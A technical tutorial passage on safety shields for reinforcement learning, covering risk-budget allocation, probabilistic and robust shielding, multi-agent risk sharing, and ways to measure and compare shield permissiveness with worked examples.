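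The same holds for properties. Giving each of k properties an equal limit of d/k is simple but often wasteful. Iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams developed for planning vehicle paths under uncertainty, improves on this division step by step. The algorithm finds the best plan for the current limits, then moves part of the unused risk to a property whose limit constrains the plan. No limit falls below the risk the current plan uses, so that plan remains available and the result never gets worse.

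Suppose a drone has a total risk budget of 0.06 for three properties: no collision, no empty battery and no entry into restricted airspace. It must commit to one of four routes.

| Route | Collision | Battery | Airspace | Total risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 120 s |
| Avenue | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 90 s |
| Alley | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 70 s |
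| Gap | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 60 s |

Equal limits of 0.020 allow the detour and the avenue, so the drone takes the avenue. Only the collision limit rules out the alley. On the avenue, 0.012 of the battery limit and 0.010 of the airspace limit are unused. Moving half of each amount to the collision limit gives collision, battery and airspace limits of 0.031, 0.014 and 0.015, which still add up to 0.060. The alley now meets all three limits and saves 20 seconds. Moving all the unused risk would have lowered the airspace limit to 0.010 and ruled out the alley.

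Further rounds never switch the route from the alley to the gap. On the alley, the battery and airspace rules use 0.016 of the 0.06 budget, so the collision limit can't rise above 0.044, but the gap needs 0.045. The gap would still meet the total budget exactly, with limits of 0.045, 0.003 and 0.012. When there are separate routes to choose from, improving the limits step by step can miss the best division of the budget, so the designer would do better to check the total risk directly.

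### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The agent can also divide the risk as it goes. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to each state s a number q, the violation probability still allowed from there. The initial budget is the limit for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and also a new budget for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

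1. The expected next budget is at most q.
2. No state's new budget is smaller than an upper bound on V for that state.

The second rule ensures that the agent can always continue, and it forces the budget of an unsafe state to be 1. Together, the rules keep the violation probability of the whole run at or below the current budget q. With no steps left, the violation probability is 1 in an unsafe state, where q is also 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the bound holds for runs of n steps, then the violation probability over n + 1 steps is at most the expected next budget, which is at most q. By induction, the bound holds for every n, and so for endless runs.

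Suppose the rover starts on cell 1 with a budget of 0.02, descends, and then climbs. If it slips to cell 3, it needs a budget of at least 0.110 there. A slip has probability 0.1, so reserving this amount uses 0.011 of the initial budget. This leaves a budget of at most 0.010 for the case in which the ground holds and the rover returns to cell 1, because a safe return doesn't restore what the first descent used. A second descent needs 0.011, so the rover can't make it with certainty, although it could choose at random and descend with probability 0.91. The shield with a per-step threshold of 0.02 would have allowed repeated trips.

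The bound on V must be an upper bound. Ordinary value iteration approaches V from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. They prove that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as this bound becomes exact, provided some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

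Experiments with the shield covered six environments with 81 to more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly on two maps where the direct path led through lava. It clearly outperformed two common algorithms that learn to respect a risk limit but cannot guarantee that they will.

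### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 2025 method needs exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval estimated from samples. The shield requires the expected next budget to stay within the current one even for the worst probabilities in these intervals.

The union bound also guarantees 95% confidence that all the intervals of a model with 1,000 transitions are correct if each interval has an error probability of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. If they are all correct, the probability of a violation during the run is at most its risk limit p. The possibility of a wrong interval raises this bound to 0.05 + p, so a very small p does not make the overall bound very small unless the confidence is also very high.

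The researchers tested the method on two variants of each of three environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, the shields met the required safety level, and rewards were close to those obtained with a known model. Shields built from simple estimates of the probabilities often failed to meet the safety level when there were few samples. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a limit of 1%, so for small limits the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

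Two other methods learn more during operation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the estimated probabilities, the shield and the policy together, but assumes the states and possible transitions are known. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model and also adds a risk value to the state. Its guarantee depends on how accurate its learned risk estimates are, and its theory is mainly about deterministic environments.

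### Learning which risks to reserve

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* divides the budget according to what an agent has tried to do. The shield at first allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through the agent's recorded choices, each with the history that led to it, and adds a choice to the shield if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order in which the program checks the choices. In the example with two rooms, the first fatal action it checks uses up the whole budget.

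The shield can also be expanded to allow more actions during operation, but only between episodes. If it were expanded at every step, it would allow the fatal action in room 1 on runs that reach room 1, and the fatal action in room 2 on the other runs. Allowing either action looks safe on its own, but allowing both this way makes every run fail.

Tracking the total risk taken so far does not solve this. The paper's "optimistic" shield adds up the extra risk of each choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. In either room, the total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows both fatal actions. The "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the room the agent did not enter, which makes it safe, but it was overly conservative in the tests.

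The table gives results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. Each entry shows the risk under the shield and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The per-step shield here limits how much an action may add to the minimal risk.

| Environment | Limit | No risk allowed | Per-step threshold | Built from records | Grown between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
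| Corridor with a pit | 0.10 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.047 / 84% |
| Drone, small map | 0.20 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Drone, large map | 0.20 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.200 / 74% | 0.197 / 73% |

The per-step threshold broke the limit in two of these four cases, and in a third it allowed no more than the strictest shield. On the large drone map it was both safe and more permissive, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The constructed shields suit agents whose behaviour repeats. For an agent that acted at random on the large drone map, they allowed barely more than a shield that permits no risk.

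None of these methods sets separate limits for several properties. The 2025 and 2026 shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can enforce a joint limit, because several safety properties combined form one safety property with a larger monitor. The constructed shields can do the same if the model includes the monitors. Enforcing a joint limit this way requires the product that splitting was meant to avoid.

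For separate limits, a natural extension would carry one budget per property and apply the first rule to each, but the second rule would have to change. After action a in the earlier example, each property alone has a minimal risk of 0, so budgets of 0 and 0 would pass separate checks even though no policy can meet both. The shield would need the set of budget combinations jointly achievable from each state, which multi-objective analysis computes.

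### Promises that hold with high probability

Contracts between agents can also allow for failure. Suppose agent 1 promises a property G, and agent 2 must maintain a property H that depends on G. If G fails with probability at most d₁ whatever agent 2 does, and the probability that G holds but H fails is at most d₂, then H fails with probability at most d₁ + d₂, because in every run where H fails, either G also fails or G holds.

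The rule extends to ordered contracts like those in the car platoon. If any promises fail, one of them comes first in the order. If each of the nine controlled cars has a probability of at most 0.001 that its promise is this first failure, then the probability that any promise fails is at most 0.009. For circular contracts, the designer can instead count the promises that fail first in time. Multiplying the cars' success probabilities would need a further assumption, such as independence, which fails if ice on the road can affect several cars at once.

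The sum is often too high because it counts every broken promise of agent 1 as a failure of H. A more exact bound is the highest probability that H fails over all behaviour that keeps G with probability at least 1 − d₁. Computing it is another multi-objective problem. It needs agent 2's model and monitors for G and H, but not agent 1's model, so the product stays small if the promise is simple.

### Sharing one budget among agents

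Agents that can't communicate need fixed shares of the risk budget, and the shares must cover every possible violation. If each of the 45 pairs among ten agents collides with probability at most 0.002, the probability of any collision is at most 0.09. If each pair were allowed the full 0.09, the union bound would be 4.05, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

Agents that can communicate may transfer risk budget to one another. Suppose each agent carries its own remaining budget under the two rules above, and the designer assigns every possible violation to one responsible agent. The expected sum of the budgets then never rises, and the sum is at least 1 once a violation has occurred. So the probability of any violation is at most the initial sum. Moving 0.01 from one agent to another leaves the sum unchanged, so it preserves this bound. For example, a permanently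 parked robot can give its remaining budget to one that is still crossing a busy junction.

The first robot has to give up the risk before the second uses it. If a message is late or lost and both robots count the same 0.01 as their own, their budgets add up to 0.01 too much. A cautious protocol deducts the risk from the sender's budget before sending the message and credits the receiver only when it arrives. A lost message then wastes some of the budget but does not cause the robots to exceed the limit.

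## Measuring the permissiveness lost

Fixed risk shares, local masks and coarse models keep a system safe but also block some safe behaviour. A designer can measure this loss by comparing the split shield with the monolithic shield for the same model and specification. Repaired property shields lose no safe behaviour if their components are most permissive and the model is exact. Most other splits lose some, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what the designer counts.

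### Six measures

Let W* be the monolithic shield's winning region and M*(s) the set of actions it allows in state s. Let W and M(s) be the corresponding sets for the split shield after any repair, and let # denote the number of elements in a set.

| Measure | Formula | Needs the monolithic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Winning states kept | #W / #W* | yes |
| Safe state-action pairs kept | sum of #M(s) over W / sum of #M*(s) over W* | yes |
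| Safe joint actions kept in state s | #M(s) / #M*(s) | yes |
| Size of an agent's local mask | # actions in the mask / # actions available to the agent | no |
| Intervention rate | steps where the shield changes the action / all steps | no |
| Loss of return | return under the monolithic shield − return under the split shield | yes |

The share of states kept can greatly understate the loss, because a state counts as kept even if only one action remains there. In the five-state system used earlier for property shields, when only shield 1 uses the model that merges s1 and s2, the repaired shield forbids action a at s2. It still keeps 100% of the winning region, but only two of the three safe state-action pairs.

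Counting pairs over the whole system has a different weakness. Quiet states outnumber the critical ones, so they dominate the count. Suppose a map has 99 open states with 25 safe joint actions each and one doorway state with three. A split that keeps every safe joint action in the open states but only one in the doorway keeps 2,476 of 2,478 pairs, or 99.9%. It keeps only 33% of the pairs in the doorway, and this figure matters more if every route passes through there. The designer can weight each state by how often runs visit it, but the weights then depend on the policy.

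The measured loss also depends on the baseline. On the grid maps of Melcer and colleagues, splitting the central shield removed only 5% of the allowed joint actions but increased the average number of blocked joint actions by 72%, from 1.70 to 2.93.

Adalat and colleagues define the size of a local mask as in the table and call it cardinality permissiveness. A value of 1 means the mask removes nothing. The designer can compute this measure without a monolithic shield, but it does not distinguish actions that had to be removed from those removed only because the shield was split. On cell 1 of the rover's slope, for instance, the most permissive shield scores 1/2 because descending is unsafe there.

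The intervention rate depends on the controller as well as the shield. A learner that has stopped proposing blocked actions causes no interventions, however strict the shield is. A more informative test is to record the proposals of a policy trained without a shield and check them against both shields. The rejections made only by the split shield are the unnecessary interventions.

### When only one of ten agents may act

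Suppose each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, and at most one may choose 1. The n + 1 safe joint actions are the one where every agent chooses 0 and the n where exactly one agent chooses 1. For two agents, this is the empty-cell example.

A safe rectangle contains at most two of the safe joint actions. If two agents' masks both contained 1, the rectangle would include a joint action in which both agents choose 1, which is unsafe. So at most one mask contains 1, and every other mask is {0}. The remaining mask has at most two actions, so the rectangle contains at most 2 × 1 × … × 1 = 2 joint actions. With ten agents, it therefore keeps at most 2 of the 11 safe joint actions, or about 18%.

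The average mask size looks much better. One agent keeps both its actions and nine keep half of theirs, which averages 55%.

If up to k agents may choose 1 at once, as when k robots can share a power supply, then by the same argument the largest rectangle contains 2ᵏ joint actions.

| Agents out of ten that may choose 1 | Safe joint actions | Largest safe rectangle | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
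| 1 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 7% |
| 4 | 386 | 16 | 4% |
| 8 | 1,013 | 256 | 25% |
| 9 | 1,023 | 512 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

Relaxing the rule to let up to four agents choose 1, instead of only one, lowers the share of safe joint actions that the rectangle keeps, because the number of safe joint actions grows faster than the rectangle. Even if the rule excludes only the joint action in which all ten agents choose 1, the rectangle leaves out about half of the safe ones.

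Agents that count steps can take turns. If agent 1 may choose 1 at the first step, agent 2 at the second and so on, each of the 11 safe joint actions becomes available at some point in every ten steps. Taking turns changes which sequences of joint actions are possible but not how many. Over ten steps, the local masks still allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, while the central shield allows 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

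Whether taking turns helps depends on the task. Suppose each of ten robots has to cross a shared cell once every ten steps, and no two need it at the same step. If the robots can wait for their turns, all ten cross in each ten-step cycle, whereas a permanent right of way lets only one cross. If each robot must instead cross at the step when it needs to, and that step is random, its turn falls on that step one time in ten. On average, one robot then crosses per cycle, the same as with a permanent right of way.

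### Estimating the loss without the monolithic shield

Most designers split a shield because they cannot compute the whole one, so they cannot calculate the exact shares either. They can still compute both shields on several smaller instances, with fewer agents or a smaller map, and look at the trend. A single small instance can mislead. In the example where one agent may act, two agents keep 67% of the safe joint actions, three keep 50%, four keep 40% and ten keep only 18%, so a designer who measured only two agents would badly overestimate the share that ten keep. The smaller instances should also preserve how often the agents interact, since two robots in a hall built for ten rarely meet.

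Checking the full system can show whether some blocked actions needed to be blocked. When the split shield blocks a joint action in a state it covers, the block was unnecessary if the split shield can continue from every possible next state. The monolithic shield allows such an action, because the agents could take it and then follow the split shield. The block was necessary if a search a few steps ahead finds that the environment can force a violation after the action. If neither check succeeds, the block remains unclassified.

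Suppose that, of 1,000 randomly chosen blocked joint actions, 300 were blocked unnecessarily, 600 were blocked necessarily and 100 are unresolved. Then between 30% and 40% of the sampled blocks rule out safe behaviour, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. When safe combinations are rare, it helps to sample separately from the joint actions that differ from an allowed one in a single agent's choice. With ten agents and at most one permitted to act, only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe, so uniform sampling would seldom find the nine safe ones that the shield blocks.

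This method does not count winning states that the split shield leaves out entirely. For property shields, the intersection of the local winning regions limits how many such states there can be, because it contains W*. The split shield therefore keeps at least a share of W* equal to the size of W divided by the size of that intersection.

### Comparing shields by the behaviour they allow

The oldest way to compare permissiveness is by inclusion, without numbers. Bernet and colleagues call one strategy at least as permissive as another if it allows every play the other allows, from every starting position. They argue that a more permissive strategy copes better with temporary faults that disable some actions and leaves more room for later refinement. The second advantage applies directly to component shields, because anything one of them blocks is missing from their intersection.

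Inclusion often fails to rank two shields. At the empty cell, for instance, neither of the two right-of-way rectangles contains the other.

Beyond safety, there may be no most permissive winning strategy, as the earlier liveness example showed. Bernet and colleagues prove that a game has one only if it is essentially a safety game. The reasoning is the same as in that example. Suppose an infinite play never leaves the winning region but still loses. A winning strategy can follow this play for any finite number of steps, so a most permissive strategy would have to allow the whole play and would therefore not be winning.

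### Penalties for blocked actions

A numerical penalty can rank strategies that inclusion leaves unranked. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, give each of the controller's moves a weight, which the strategy pays whenever it blocks that move. The mean penalty of an infinite play is

lim sup (1/n) × (total weight of the moves blocked in the first n steps),

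and the penalty of a strategy is the highest mean penalty over all the plays it allows, or infinite if one of those plays loses.

In the example of the rover on the slope, suppose every move has weight 1. The most permissive shield blocks "descend" on cell 1 and nothing on cell 0. The worst play for this measure alternates between the two cells, so the mean penalty is 1/2. An overcautious shield that also blocks "descend" on cell 0 keeps a rover there forever, so the penalty is 1 at every step.

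The weights can reverse this ranking. If the penalty for blocking the descent from cell 0 is only 0.2, the overcautious shield incurs 0.2 per step and scores better than the most permissive one, because it never lets the rover reach the cell where blocking is heavily penalised. A low mean penalty therefore does not prove that a shield allows much behaviour.

Averaging can also reduce the penalty for a recurring restriction to 0. In an example from Bouyer and colleagues, the controller may stay in a state for any finite number of moves but must leave it again and again. Blocking "stay" has a penalty of 2. If the controller blocks it once every k moves and k keeps growing, the mean penalty approaches 0, although the blocking never stops. This requires unlimited memory, because with finite memory k cannot grow without bound and the mean penalty stays above 0.

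Bouyer and colleagues prove that a strategy with the lowest possible penalty always exists. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the largest weight, but exponential in the number of priorities, which are the labels that encode the winning condition.

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extend penalties to games with chance, where the controller must meet a bound on a probability or an expected reward. They define two totals:

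- The static penalty adds the weights of the blocked actions over all states.
- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum of the weights blocked during a run, for the worst behaviour the controller allows.

If a shield blocks one action of weight 1 in a state that a run reaches with probability at most 0.01 and never visits more than once, the static penalty is 1 and the dynamic penalty is at most 0.01. The static penalty suits a designer who wants to preserve options everywhere, including in rare emergencies, while the dynamic penalty reflects ordinary operation.

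In one example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. If the expected number of moves to the goal must be at most 5, the most permissive controller that does not randomize which actions it blocks has to block one action. If the limit is 16, it blocks none.

Randomizing the restrictions can lower the penalty. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, another earns nothing, and the expected reward must be at least 0.5. A fixed set of allowed actions must exclude the second action, at a penalty of 1. A controller that excludes it half the time meets the requirement at a penalty of 0.5.

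But then an optimum may no longer exist. Suppose an agent can wait or finish, and it must eventually finish with probability 1. Blocking "wait" with any positive probability guarantees this. The shield becomes more permissive as that probability shrinks, but at 0 the agent can wait forever.

Finding the most permissive controller is NP-hard, so large instances may take exponential time. Dräger and colleagues encode the problem for a mixed-integer solver, with a variable y(s, a) that is 1 if the controller allows action a in state s and 0 otherwise. For static penalties with weights ψ(s, a), the solver minimizes the sum of ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)), with a small extra term to break ties. Every state must keep at least one allowed action, and even the worst allowed behaviour must meet the required bound. Solvers find successively better solutions, so a designer who runs out of time still has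 a correct controller, though perhaps not the most permissive one.

### Which agent bears the interventions

With several agents, the total permissiveness lost does not show which agents lost it. *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and Dimitrova, 2019) addresses this problem for shields that correct agents at run time. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019), a presentation that covers this work and a warehouse case study, lists two kinds of cost. One counts interferences, and the other assigns different costs to interfering with different agents. A fair shield also does not keep interfering with the same agent.

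Minimizing cost can conflict with fairness. Suppose two warehouse robots meet ten times at a narrow aisle, and one has to stop each time. Stopping the loaded robot costs 3 and stopping the empty one costs 1. The minimum-cost shield always stops the empty robot, for a total cost of 10. A shield that alternates has a total cost of 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20, but it stops both robots equally often.

The designer should report mask sizes and intervention rates for each agent as well as on average, because the average can hide an uneven split. When one of ten agents has the right of way at any time, the average mask size is 55% whether or not the agents take turns. If the same agent always has the right of way, it keeps 100% of its actions and the other nine keep 50%, whereas taking turns gives every agent an average of 55% over a full cycle.

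### Whether more permissive shields perform better

If one shield allows every policy that another allows, its best return is at least as high, because the best policy under the stricter shield is still available. But the number of actions a shield allows may not predict its return. Suppose the joint action (1, 0) at the empty cell gives a reward of 10, (0, 1) gives 2 and (0, 0) gives 0. Each right-of-way rectangle keeps two of these three safe joint actions, but one allows a reward of 10 and the other only 2.

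Agents also do not necessarily learn the best policy available to them. Adalat and colleagues argue that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, so they select contracts by the observed team return rather than by mask size. For example, two robots that meet in a wide corridor can each pass on their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass. Otherwise, they stop safely and lose time. The most permissive masks allow all four joint actions, but robots that explore at random choose the same side only half the time. A mask that allows only "left" keeps one of the four joint actions, and the robots always pass. If ten robots must all choose the same side, random choices match in only 2 of 1,024 cases.

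The published experiments of Adalat and colleagues do not isolate this effect. Contracts did better than the stricter unilateral masks. The runs with the central shield also trained policies centrally, so comparing them with the contract runs changes both the shield and the learning method. A direct test would keep the learner fixed and vary only how strict the certified contract is.

Comparisons that keep the learning algorithm fixed give mixed results. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report that neither central nor factored shields worsened the learned policies, except on the MIT map, where the return was much lower with factored shields. Melcer and colleagues, who measured both allowed actions and returns for the same shields, found no consistent difference in return on the grid maps. Their splits removed so few joint actions that these results don't show how a large loss of permissiveness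 would affect return.

A designer can separate the two influences by testing a reduced instance where all agents observe the full state. Dynamic programming gives the best possible return under each shield, and training the same learner with several random seeds gives the return it reaches. Suppose the best returns are 100 under the monolithic shield and 95 under the split one, and the learner reaches 80 and 88. Splitting the shield lowered the best possible return by 5, but it also reduced the learner's shortfall from 20 to 7. This learner therefore does better with the split shield, while a learner that comes close to the optimum under both would do better with the monolithic one.
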